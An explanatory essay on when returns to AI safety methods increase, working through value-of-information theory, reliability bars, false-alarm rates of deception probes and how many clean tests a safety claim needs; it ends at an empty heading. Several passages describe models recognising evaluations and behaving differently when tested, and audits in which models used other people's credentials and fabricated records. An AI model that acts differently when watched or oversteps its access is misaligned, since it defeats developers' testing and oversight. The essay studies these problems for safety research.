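# Threshold effects and complementarities that can make returns to AI safety methods increasing

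## How the returns to a safety method can rise instead of fall

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Researchers, money and computing power are limited, so funders and AI companies have to choose how much each branch of the field receives. People debating this choice usually assume diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort on a method adds less value than the one before. If they are right, extra effort tends to add more value when it goes to a neglected method, and spreading effort widely looks sensible.

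The returns to a safety method can increase rather than diminish for at least two reasons. The method may be worth nothing until it is reliable enough to change someone's decision, or worth little until a second method is available to go with it. In both cases, each further unit of effort can add more value than the last over some range, so a method that looks like a poor investment after its first million dollars may be a good one after its tenth.

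### What a safety method is worth

A safety method is any technique that lowers the chance of serious harm from an AI system, or helps people lower it. Behavioural tests measure only what a system says and does in chosen situations. For example, testers might ask a model for help with a cyberattack and record whether it refuses. Interpretability tools read or describe what happens inside a model, such as its activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. Training methods change the model itself. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes two examples: giving a model feedback on its responses, and training it to stop producing harmful ones.

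To compare such different things, take the value of a method to be the reduction it brings in the chance of serious harm. If a disaster has a 10 percent chance without the method and a 7 percent chance with it, the method is worth three percentage points. (This holds the severity of the harm fixed. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describe risk assessment as the attempt to understand both severity and likelihood.)

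A training method changes the system directly, so even a modest improvement may prevent some harm, whereas a test or an interpretability tool prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. According to Casper and Mindermann, companies and regulators currently use assessments to determine whether a risk crosses a threshold that demands action, and the result can determine whether a system that cost billions of dollars is deployed. When a method's value depends on such a decision, there is less reason to expect that value to grow smoothly as the method improves.

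### Five shapes

The table gives five ways a method's value could change as the effort behind it grows. Value is shown as a percentage of what the full effort would achieve.

| Share of full effort | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | 0 | 50 | 71 | 87 | 100 |
| Linear | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Convex | 0 | 6 | 25 | 56 | 100 |
| S-shaped | 0 | 16 | 50 | 84 | 100 |
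| Step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A concave curve shows diminishing returns. Here value grows with the square root of effort, so the first quarter of the effort adds 50 points and the last quarter adds 13. On the convex curve, which shows increasing returns, value grows with the square of effort, so the same quarters add 6 and 44 points. On the S-shaped curve, returns increase at first and diminish later. The step represents a method with a reliability bar, a level of accuracy or assurance it must reach before it can change a decision and so have any value for that decision. In the table, the method reaches its bar at 60 percent of the effort. Someone who compared all five methods after a quarter of the effort would rank them very differently, although they all reach the same value in the end.

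An early argument for S-shaped returns in security work comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. In it, a fictional security expert explains that a little advice will not rescue a badly run drone company, because progress multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. Suppose the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice improves them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success is still almost zero. The same fivefold improvement would lift a project from a 15 percent chance to about 47 percent, but from 90 percent to only about 98. Measured in percentage points, returns increase until success is as likely as failure, then diminish. Yudkowsky offers the curve as a rule of thumb and gives no data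 for it, so it shows how S-shaped returns could arise, but not that any particular safety project has them.

### From effort to reliability, and from reliability to value

The relationship between effort and value has two stages. Effort *e* determines a method's reliability *r*(*e*), a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of dangerous models that a test catches or the share of situations in which a trained model behaves as its developers intended. Reliability then determines value *V*(*r*). One stage can have increasing returns while the other has diminishing returns, and people often misjudge the overall returns by considering only one stage.

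Whether value is convex in effort depends on the second derivative of the combined function, the rate at which its slope changes. Where this is positive, returns are increasing; where it is negative, they are diminishing. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, give the general rule for one function inside another, which here becomes:

second derivative of V(r(e)) = V″(r) × r′(e)² + V′(r) × r″(e)

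One prime marks a slope and two primes mark the change in a slope. The first term is the curvature of the second stage multiplied by the square of the rate at which effort raises reliability. It is positive whenever value is convex in reliability. The second term is the curvature of the first stage multiplied by how much value a little extra reliability adds. If each gain in reliability takes more effort than the previous one, r″ is negative and so is the second term. When the first term is positive and the second is negative, the sign of the sum depends on which is larger in magnitude.

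Diminishing returns to effort in making a method reliable can exactly cancel the increasing returns to reliability itself. Suppose value is the square of reliability, so a half-reliable method delivers only a quarter of the possible value. If reliability grows with the square root of effort, a quarter of the effort is enough to make the method half reliable. A quarter of the effort then delivers a quarter of the value, half delivers half, and returns are constant. If reliability instead grows with the cube root of effort, returns diminish from the start, even though value still depends on reliability in the same way. Someone who expects increasing returns therefore has to show that a half-reliable tool is worth much less than half as much as a reliable one, and also say how much effort it takes to get from half reliable to fully reliable.

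Often the returns increase only up to a point. Suppose that each unit of effort halves the method's remaining errors. The first four units then raise reliability from zero to 50, 75, 88 and 94 percent, each adding less than the one before. If value is still the square of reliability, it rises to 25, 56, 77 and 88 percent of the maximum. The second unit adds 31 points where the first added 25, and after that the gains shrink. The value curve is S-shaped and is steepest where reliability is one half.

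A step is much harder to cancel. The formula does not apply at the jump, which has no second derivative, but below the bar the value is zero however little effort the reliability took. If each gain in reliability takes more effort than the last, the jump only moves further out. When each unit of effort halves the errors, reaching a bar of 90 percent takes about 3.3 units and reaching 99 percent takes about 6.6. In both cases, work that stops short of the bar produces no value.

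### Diminishing returns in a published model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI company under regulation, is a recent example of the standard assumption with both stages written out. The company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, which lowers the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophic loss of control arrives. The first stage is concave in the numerical scenario, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety. Moving all the computing power into safety research therefore multiplies that share by 20 but the speed of learning by only 2.74. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*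 (Gan, 2026), applies the same technology to whether customers or capability research should give up computing power for safety.

The second stage is also concave if measured by hazard removed, because the first halving removes half of the original hazard and the next removes a quarter. But the hazard is a rate, and people ultimately care about the chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe. In the model, that chance is e raised to the power −H, where H is the hazard added up over the whole period. If the chance starts at 0.4 percent, halving H repeatedly raises it to 6 percent, then 25, then 50, then 71. The gains rise for three halvings and then fall. The turning point is at H = 1, where the risk of catastrophe is 63 percent. Gan's scenario, which takes its judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, starts at a 75 percent risk, so it is already past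 most of the range in which gains rise. A pessimist who puts the risk at 99 percent and an optimist who puts it at 10 percent can accept the same model of safety knowledge and still disagree about whether the next halving will be worth more than the last.

The same model also produces a step in returns once a regulator enforces a ceiling on the hazard. In the scenario, the hazard of operating the final and most capable AI model with no safety knowledge would be about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings, and at least 17.2 months with all computing power on safety. Five halvings cut the hazard by a factor of 32, which protects people a great deal if the company runs the AI model anyway, but the hazard is still over the limit. The same safety knowledge can thus have diminishing returns in reducing harm directly, but it must reach a reliability bar before it affects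 whether the AI model may be run.

These results are theoretical. The scenario assumes a concave learning curve, while the paper's general results require only that more safety computing power speeds up learning. Gan also points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

### Complements and substitutes

The discussion so far has treated each method separately. Two methods interact when the amount one adds depends on whether the other is present. Suppose method A alone lowers the chance of serious harm by 2 percentage points and method B alone lowers it by 3. If both together lower it by 9, A adds 2 points without B and 6 with it. The methods are then complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is present. If both together lower it by only 4, A adds 2 points without B and 1 with it. The methods are then substitutes, meaning each is worth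 less when the other is present. If both together lower it by exactly 5, the methods do not interact. The relation always runs in both directions, because it depends only on whether the joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

Safeguards that are substitutes can still be worth using together. Developers commonly stack several imperfect safeguards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls defence-in-depth. If two filters each independently stop half of all harmful outputs, together they stop 75 percent. The second filter adds 25 percentage points instead of the 50 it would add on its own, so the filters are substitutes by this definition.

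Two complementary safety methods that each have diminishing returns can have increasing returns when people develop them together. Suppose one method is a test that finds faults in a model and the other is a training method that removes the faults the test finds. The share of faults removed is the product of the two methods' reliabilities. As before, each unit of effort on either method halves that method's errors. If the training method stays at 50 percent reliability and only the test improves, the share of faults removed rises from 25 percent to 37.5 and then 43.75, and each gain is smaller than the last. If both methods improve together, with one unit of effort on each per round, the share is 25 percent after the first round, 56 after the second and 77 after the third. The second round adds 31 percentage points, compared with 25 for the first.

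The choice of numbers is not doing much work here. If both methods receive the same effort *t*, the second derivative of the product is

r_A″ × r_B + 2 × r_A′ × r_B′ + r_A × r_B″

where the subscripts mark the two methods. With diminishing returns to each, the outer terms are negative. But they contain the reliabilities themselves, which are close to zero at the beginning, while the middle term is positive. So whenever both methods start from zero reliability and improve at some ordinary finite rate, their joint returns increase at first. They must diminish eventually, since no reliability can exceed 1.

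Complementarity alone does not guarantee increasing returns. If each method's reliability grows with the square root of effort, the product of the two grows linearly. If each grows more slowly, such as with effort to the power 0.4, the methods are still complements, but their joint returns diminish at every level of effort. When each method has diminishing returns by itself, however, only complementarity can make the joint returns increase, and it has to be strong enough to outweigh the diminishing returns of both methods.

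### Which shapes do real methods have?

All of these shapes are possible in theory. We need evidence to tell which of them real safety methods have, and therefore whether a fixed amount of effort does more good in one place or in several. One reason to take complementarity seriously is evaluation awareness, in which models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Casper and Mindermann report that the testing organisation Apollo Research saw so much of it in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A second method that showed when a model was treating a situation as a test might restore some of the tests' value.

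Limited use of a safety method does not by itself show that more work on it would have low returns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers apply adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, to almost all of the most advanced models, while interpretability tools have seen little use in production systems. Interpretability might be a weak method, a strong method on the flat early part of an S-shaped curve, or a useful method that still lacks its complement. The first explanation would be a reason to move effort elsewhere, and the other two would be reasons to add more. Choosing between them requires knowing which decisions the tools could change and how good they would have to be to change them.

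## Why weak evidence about an AI system may not change any decision

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model starts with a prior probability that the model is misaligned. The developer updates this probability on evidence, such as a test result, and then takes the action with the best expected outcome. The value of information is how much the evidence improves the expected outcome. It equals the average expected outcome of the best action after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, minus the expected outcome of the best action without the evidence. If the same action is best after every result, the value of information is zero.

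Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, model a company that has deployed an AI agent and pays people to review its work. They prove that the reviews are worth nothing, however many sessions the reviewers score, if the company cannot repair anything or has set its repair schedule in advance. The reviews are also worth nothing if repairs are free and engineers can fix every fault without knowing which ones matter. (These results are derived from the model, not estimated from their data, which come from an AI system that conducts job interviews.) Evidence can therefore lose its value because nobody can act on it. It can also be too weak to act on, even when the decision is still open.

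### Deploying a model or holding it back

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. Deploying it yields +1 if it is aligned and −20 if it is misaligned, and holding it back yields 0. With no further evidence, deploying is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, so the developer holds it back. Deploying is better only if the probability of misalignment falls below 1 in 21, or about 4.8 percent.

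Now add a test that gives the right answer with probability *q*, whether the model is aligned or misaligned. A fail makes the developer more worried, and the model stays where it was. Only a pass could change anything. An aligned model passes with total probability 0.9*q* and a misaligned one with probability 0.1(1 − *q*), so a policy of deploying after a pass is worth

0.9q − 20 × 0.1 × (1 − q) = 2.9q − 2

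When 2.9*q* − 2 is negative, where *q* is the test's accuracy, the developer does better to ignore the test. The test is therefore worth max(0, 2.9*q* − 2), which is zero unless accuracy exceeds 2/2.9, or about 69 percent.

| Accuracy of the test | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a fail | Best action after a pass | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.9% | 14.3% | Hold back | 0 |
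| 70% | 4.5% | 20.6% | Deploy | 0.03 |
| 80% | 2.7% | 30.8% | Deploy | 0.32 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% | Deploy | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | Deploy | 0.90 |

Passing the 60 percent test lowers the developer's estimate of the chance of misalignment by almost a third, to 6.9 percent, but that is still too high for the developer to deploy the system.

This reliability bar is gentler than the step described earlier, because value rises gradually from zero at 69 percent accuracy, by 0.029 for each further percentage point. A test that has only just cleared the bar therefore adds little value. Combined with an ordinary learning curve, this gives S-shaped returns. If a test starts out no better than a coin toss and each unit of effort halves its errors, its accuracy rises to 75 percent, then 87.5, then about 94. The first unit of effort adds 0.18 to the value, the second adds 0.36, and the third adds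 0.18.

### How the prior and the stakes move the bar

Let *p* be the prior probability of misalignment and *L* the loss from deploying a misaligned model, on a scale where deploying an aligned model has a benefit of 1. Deploying then has an expected loss of *pL* and an expected benefit of 1 − *p*. Without a test, the developer deploys if the benefit is larger and holds back if the loss is larger. A test that is equally accurate on aligned and misaligned models can change that decision only if its accuracy exceeds the larger of these two quantities divided by their sum. A perfect test is worth the smaller of the two.

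| Chance of misalignment | Loss if misaligned | Best action without a test | Accuracy needed | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | Deploy | 83% | 0.20 |
| 4.8% (1 in 21) | 20 | Either | 50% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 20 | Hold back | 69% | 0.90 |
| 30% | 20 | Hold back | 90% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 5 | Deploy | 64% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 100 | Hold back | 92% | 0.90 |

A test must be more accurate to change the decision when the developer is already confident about what to do, in either direction. At a 1 percent risk, the developer would deploy anyway, and a test has to be good enough for a fail to outweigh that confidence. At a risk of exactly 1 in 21, the two actions are equally good, so even slight evidence can decide between them, and a test that is 51 percent accurate is worth a little (about 0.02). Raising the possible loss from 20 to 100 does not make weak tests more useful here.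 It raises the required accuracy from 69 to 92 percent, because the developer needs much stronger reassurance before deploying. If the failures in question are rare, gathering that reassurance is a further problem.

So two developers can agree about how good a 75 percent test is and still disagree about whether it is worth running. A developer who thinks the chance of misalignment is 10 percent gains 0.18 from the test, while one who thinks the chance is 30 percent gains nothing.

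### The first small amount of information

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that something similar holds well beyond choices between two actions. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001; final version 2002) restates their theorem. A number θ measures how much information a test provides, with θ = 0 meaning none. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states of the world and possible test results, and that the probability of each result changes smoothly as θ rises from zero. It also assumes that the best action changes continuously as θ rises from zero, and that at zero it is the same whatever the result. Under these assumptions, the marginal value of information at zero is zero. If information is worth anything at some larger θ, its value must therefore have increasing returns somewhere between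 zero and that θ.

The reason is short. With no information the developer takes some action *a*₀ after every result. A little information shifts probability from some results to others, but to a first approximation the developer is still taking *a*₀ after all of them. Write μ(*s*) for the prior probability of state *s*, *u*(*a*₀, *s*) for the payoff, and *q*′(*y* | *s*) for the rate at which the probability of result *y* changes. Then

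slope of value at zero = Σₛ μ(s) × u(a₀, s) × Σᵧ q′(y | s) = 0

because the probabilities of all the results in a given state always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. Small adjustments to the action don't rescue the slope either, since *a*₀ was already the best choice and moving slightly away from it gains nothing to first order.

Real developers have more options than the two in the deploy-or-hold example. They can release a model to a few users, or add monitoring. Suppose the developer can set any level of restriction between 0 and 1, where 0 is right for an aligned model and 1 for a misaligned one, and the loss is the square of the distance from the right level. The best level is then the probability of misalignment, so even a weak test result changes it slightly. With a 10 percent prior, a test with 60 percent accuracy removes 1.5 percent of the expected loss, an 80 percent test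 removes 17 percent, a 90 percent test removes 39 percent and a perfect test removes all of it. A test no longer has to reach a minimum accuracy to affect the decision, but each additional point of accuracy still removes more of the loss than the one before.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, put these cases into one framework. They prove that information has value only if it can move belief out of the range in which every action that was best before remains best. For the developer with the 10 percent prior, that range is a probability of misalignment from 1 in 21 to 1. If the prior is well inside such a range, a small shift in belief has no value. If two actions tie at the prior, the value is proportional to the size of the shift. If the best action varies smoothly with belief, the value is proportional to the square of the shift.

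Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to infinitely many states and results, with separate conditions for the decision and the evidence. The decision meets its condition if the best action is unique for every belief, so that small changes in belief bring only small changes in action. When two actions tie, a small change in belief can cause a large change in action, which is why the developer at 1 in 21 benefits from a weak test. For the evidence, the probabilities of the results must change at a finite rate as information increases from zero, and the updated belief after each result must approach the prior as information falls to zero.

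The requirement on beliefs fails when a small amount of information means a small chance of learning the truth. In one of their examples, a certain result can occur in only one of the two states, and θ governs how often it does. Even if the result is rare, it reveals the true state when it occurs, so the value of information rises as soon as θ is above zero. De Lara and Gossner add that rare events of this kind have value at the margin only if a single occurrence would be enough to reverse the decision, or if the decision was already close to a tie or smoothly adjustable.

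De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, give a condition that does not depend on the decision. If the ratio of the average distance between the updated belief and the prior to θ goes to zero as θ does, the marginal value of a little information is zero for every decision-maker, whatever their preferences. The condition is tight in the sense that if the ratio stays positive, then under general assumptions a little information has positive marginal value for some set of payoffs. In the deploy-or-hold test, if θ is the test's accuracy above 50 percent, the average shift in belief is 0.36θ, so the ratio is 0.36 and the condition fails. Accuracy slightly above 50 percent is still worthless to the developer who faces a loss of 20. With a loss of 9, the two actions would tie at the same prior, so any accuracy above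 50 percent would help.

Chade and Schlee show that once information has a price, the effect does not depend on the units used to measure it. If the first small amount costs something and brings no marginal benefit, changing the units does not make small purchases worthwhile. People will tend to buy a lot of information or none, and to specialise in producing it. Chade and Schlee consider their conditions strong, and cite several models in which the value of information is concave throughout. But they doubt that anyone will find a general theorem guaranteeing concavity, and they construct a case in which value is convex in the number of observations at every sample size.

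When the amount of evidence is measured in a natural unit such as sample size, its value typically follows an S-shaped curve. In *The Demand for Information*, Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005) study a choice that depends on which of two states is true, with evidence accumulating gradually. The marginal value of evidence starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. As the price of evidence rises, the amount worth buying shrinks at first and then drops suddenly to zero.

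### Whitmeyer's reply

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, objects that these results depend on which tests are on offer as the amount of information grows. He measures that amount by how far the evidence moves beliefs on average, for example by the expected fall in Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. His results hold for a wide class of measures of distance between beliefs, and for any convex increasing function of the average distance. Tests that carry the same amount of information can differ greatly in usefulness. He therefore asks how value grows with the amount of information if the decision-maker always gets the most useful test of that amount, and how it grows if they always get the least useful one.

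Value is a concave function of the amount of information when the most useful test is used for each amount. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two tests to run, each the best for its amount of information. On average, this gives the midpoint of the two values and the midpoint of the two amounts (or less information, for some of Whitmeyer's measures). The best test for the midpoint amount must do at least as well, so its value is never below the average of the other two. The same holds for any other mixture, so value is concave. Even a small amount of information is therefore worth something, if more than one action is ever worth taking. With exactly two such actions, as in the deploy-or-hold example, the curve is strictly concave, but with three it can contain straight stretches. Whitmeyer also shows that concavity holds for a cautious decision-maker who has a range of priors and judges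 each test by the worst of them.

The result reverses for the least useful test. If there are finitely many states and worthwhile actions, the value of information is "almost never" concave. By this Whitmeyer means that for almost any prior (formally, a dense set of priors), the value stays at zero until the amount of information passes some positive threshold. Below that threshold, the test can change beliefs a good deal without changing which action is best.

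The two cases can differ widely, as in the deploy-or-hold example, where the developer starts with a 10 percent prior, or 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

| Test | Information | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time in either case | 0.01 bits | 0 |
| Clears 7% of aligned models, never a misaligned one | 0.01 bits | 0.06 |
| Catches 55% of misaligned models, never flags an aligned one | 0.21 bits | 0 |
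| Right 90% of the time in either case | 0.21 bits | 0.61 |
| Clears 80% of aligned models, never a misaligned one | 0.21 bits | 0.72 |

The test that catches 55 percent of misaligned models removes 44 percent of the developer's uncertainty but has no value, because neither result gives the developer a reason to change its decision. If the test catches a model, the developer would have held that model back anyway. If it doesn't, the chance of misalignment falls to 1 in 21, the point at which deploying and holding back are equally good. At this prior, any test that removed more uncertainty would have some value.

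The concavity comes from being free to choose a test that rarely gives an answer but can be trusted when it does. If the test must instead be equally accurate in both cases, it has no value until it carries about 0.04 bits, so measuring information in bits does not remove the flat stretch by itself.

### Testing a system that may hide its aims

Whitmeyer's paper is pure decision theory and does not discuss AI, so the application to AI below is an inference from it. A misaligned model may recognise behavioural tests and behave well during them, which raises the question of which kind of information the tests give a developer.

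This concern arose in Apollo Research's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment but thought that learning much in either direction would take substantial further experiments, according to a passage of Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Anthropic's own analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it, according to another passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from the model. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, partly because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. A clean result was therefore weaker evidence than it would otherwise have been, although none of this shows that the model was hiding anything.

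In the example, suppose that aligned models always pass and that a misaligned model fails only when it does not realise it is being tested. A fail then proves misalignment, but a pass is weak evidence of alignment. If a misaligned model recognises four tests in five, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only from 10 percent to 8.2. This is the least useful pattern in the table for a developer who will hold the model back unless reassured, because the test has no value to them unless it catches more than 55 percent of misaligned models. Repeating the test helps only if the model's chances of recognising different tests are independent, in which case four tests would be enough. If a model that recognises one test recognises all the others like it, running more of them would not catch any more misaligned models.

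The same test is worth much more to a developer who will deploy unless something turns up. If the prior probability of misalignment is 1 percent and catching a misaligned model avoids a loss of 20, the test is worth 0.2 times the share of misaligned models it catches. Evaluation awareness reduces that share, and the value falls in proportion, but there is no minimum detection rate the test must reach before it has value. The same test can therefore give a developer reason to stop a deployment even if it is too weak to justify going ahead with one.

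Neither of Whitmeyer's cases fits the situation exactly. The developer chooses the tests, and the model may not know what belief would change the developer's mind. Both make the situation more like the favourable case. But the unfavourable case assumes that a given amount of information arrives and that an adversary controls only how useful it is. A model that recognises tests can also reduce the amount, so further testing may not add much information, useful or not. For a developer who needs reassurance, behavioural tests alone seem closer to the unfavourable case than to the favourable one, unless other evidence, such as a reading of the model's internals, shows that the model took the test for real use.

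Even in the favourable case, returns that are concave in information need not be concave in effort. A developer who ran a perfect test on one model in ten, chosen at random, would get a tenth of the information and a tenth of the value of testing every model, with no threshold to clear. But someone would have to invent the test first, and that takes the same amount of work however often the developer plans to use it.

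## How reliable a method must be for release decisions and rare failures

The developer in the deploy-or-hold example needed a test that was right 69 percent of the time to judge one model with a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. A detector that is right 99 percent of the time can still be close to useless for a company monitoring a model in use, because the company has to find a handful of bad interactions among millions of harmless ones.

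### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose that 10 interactions in a million are bad, and that a detector catches 95 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of harmless interactions (its false-positive rate). In a million interactions, it flags on average 9.5 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 1,050 false alarms per true catch. If reviewers can check only 100 randomly chosen flags, they find about 0.1 bad interactions on average.

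| False-positive rate | False alarms per million | Bad cases found with time for 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.94 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8.7 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 9.5 |

If each unit of effort cuts the false-positive rate tenfold, the first unit lets reviewers find 0.09 more bad cases, and the next four add 0.85, 7.7, 0.8 and 0. The total follows an S-shaped curve with a very steep middle. As long as false alarms far outnumber true catches, halving the false-positive rate roughly doubles the number of bad cases reviewers find. The gains stop once reviewers can check every flag, which here happens at a false-positive rate of about 0.009 percent, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless interactions.

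When the detector raises more flags than reviewers can check, flagging a larger share of the bad cases hardly helps. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, raising the catch rate from 95 to 100 percent adds 0.005 bad cases to what the reviewers find. Hiring more reviewers makes a higher false-positive rate workable, and 1,000 checks would be enough for a rate of about 0.1 percent. Reviewers and detector accuracy are complements until reviewers can check every flag, and substitutes after that.

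Even the detector with the 1 percent rate is useful for some purposes. Reviewers who check 100 of its flags find about 0.1 bad cases on average, 95 times as many as the 0.001 they would find by checking 100 interactions at random. If they check 100 flags a day from a fresh million interactions, they find a bad case every ten or eleven days. That may be plenty for researchers who want an example of a new kind of failure, or a hint about where to look for one, and they lose only the time it takes to dismiss false leads. These uses have no sharp reliability threshold. A threshold matters when someone wants to say that few bad interactions got through, because reviewers who find 0.1 of 10 have missed almost all of them.

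If the detector blocks interactions automatically, the company needs no reviewers, but at a 1 percent false-positive rate it refuses about 1,050 harmless requests for each bad one it stops. Blocking is worthwhile if a bad interaction does more than 1,050 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, as help with a biological weapon plausibly would. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has had to accept significant false positives to miss very few dangerous biology requests, despite months of work on the classifiers. He adds that competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive models.

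### What deception detectors achieve

Several research groups have tried to detect deception with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes on language models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters could separate deceptive arguments from non-deceptive ones that the models had written. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models. They were right 70 to 80 percent of the time on models above 7 billion parameters, and more than 90 percent of the time on versions of those models trained for reasoning.

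An accuracy of 70 to 80 percent meets the 69 percent threshold in the deploy-or-hold example, but not the 90 percent a developer needs when the prior chance of misalignment is 30 percent. This comparison generously assumes that a probe can judge a whole model as well as it judges one argument. For rare failures, the probe is far too inaccurate. If 90 percent accuracy means a 10 percent error rate on both failures and non-failures, the probe raises about 11,000 false alarms for each failure it catches, and its false-positive rate is some 1,100 times too high for reviewers who can make 100 checks.

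Accuracy is a poor guide here because it doesn't show how the errors divide between false alarms and misses. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, reports detection rates at set false-positive rates, which are more useful. Its probes read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it replayed trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work) from Google's Gemini. The best probe, which looked for falsification, had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen falsifying case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 97.9 percent of the time. With the threshold set to a 2 percent false-positive rate, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the falsifying trajectories, and at 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent.

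At these rates, in the example with 10 bad interactions in a million, the looser threshold catches 5.7 bad cases and raises 20,000 false alarms, about 3,500 for each catch. The stricter one catches 1.9 and raises 10,000, about 5,300 for each catch. The stricter threshold therefore makes the reviewers' work less productive, because it removes half the false alarms but loses two thirds of the catches. These figures also make the probe look better than it is, because the false-positive rates are for single turns, and a harmless task with 20 turns gives the probe 20 chances to raise a false alarm. If its errors were independent, a probe with a 1 percent false-positive rate per turn would flag 18 percent of such tasks.

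The same AUROC looks better if the probe is used only to rank interactions. If people read the million interactions in order of the probe's score, the average bad case would have about 21,000 harmless ones ahead of it, compared with 500,000 in a random order, a 24-fold reduction. But reviewers with time for only 100 checks need some bad cases to be at the very top of the ranking, and AUROC is a poor measure of that because it averages over the whole ranking.

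### How many clean tests a claim needs

Instead of hunting for failures in use, a developer can run tests before release and try to show that failures are rare. Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* on each test and that the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

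(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Tests with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million interactions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A company that will tolerate at most 10 failures in a million needs about 300,000 clean tests to show with 95 percent confidence that its model meets that limit. If the true rate is exactly 10 in a million, 1,000 tests have a 99 percent chance of showing no failure, so a clean result from so few tests is likely whether or not the model is acceptable. The upper bound on the failure rate falls with diminishing returns, from 3 percent after 100 clean tests to 0.3 percent after 1,000 and 0.03 percent after 10,000. But if release requires a bound of 0.001 percent, 100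 tests and 10,000 tests lead to the same decision, and testing can justify release only once the number of clean tests reaches about 300,000. A single failure in *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* and the number of tests required to about 474,000.

The bound uses only the test results, so a developer with good independent reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as a long record with very similar models, could reasonably run fewer tests. More are needed if the tests are not independent, since 10,000 small variations on 50 scenarios provide less evidence than 10,000 independent tests. If a model that would otherwise fail recognises four tests in five and behaves well in those, only a fifth of the tests can reveal the failure, and the developer needs 1.5 million tests instead of 300,000. The bound also applies only to the kinds of situation tested, which may differ from those the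 model encounters in use.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and that some may never appear in routine traffic. It also reports a surprising result about evaluation awareness. Models that reasoned a lot about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Yet models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help in choosing between two models even if it gives a misleading estimate of how often either will fail, and it doesn't have to reach a particular level of reliability to be useful for that comparison.

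OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. An auditor that makes a failure 1,000 times more likely can expose it in hundreds of attempts instead of hundreds of thousands. In these audits, models have used other people's credentials and fabricated records to replace lost ones. An audit that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the 3/*n* bound then applies to the failure rate under the auditor's pressure. Converting that into a rate in ordinary use requires knowing how much the auditor raised it. When an audit finds a possible failure, OpenAI validates it and builds a fixed test around it, so audits are a useful source of hypotheses even when they give no bound.

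The rarity of bad cases also makes a detector's catch rate harder to measure than its false-positive rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.01 percent, a developer has to run the detector on about 30,000 harmless cases without one false alarm, which is feasible. Measuring the catch rate, the share of bad cases the detector flags, requires bad cases, and real ones are scarce at a rate of 10 in a million.

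### Monitors in production

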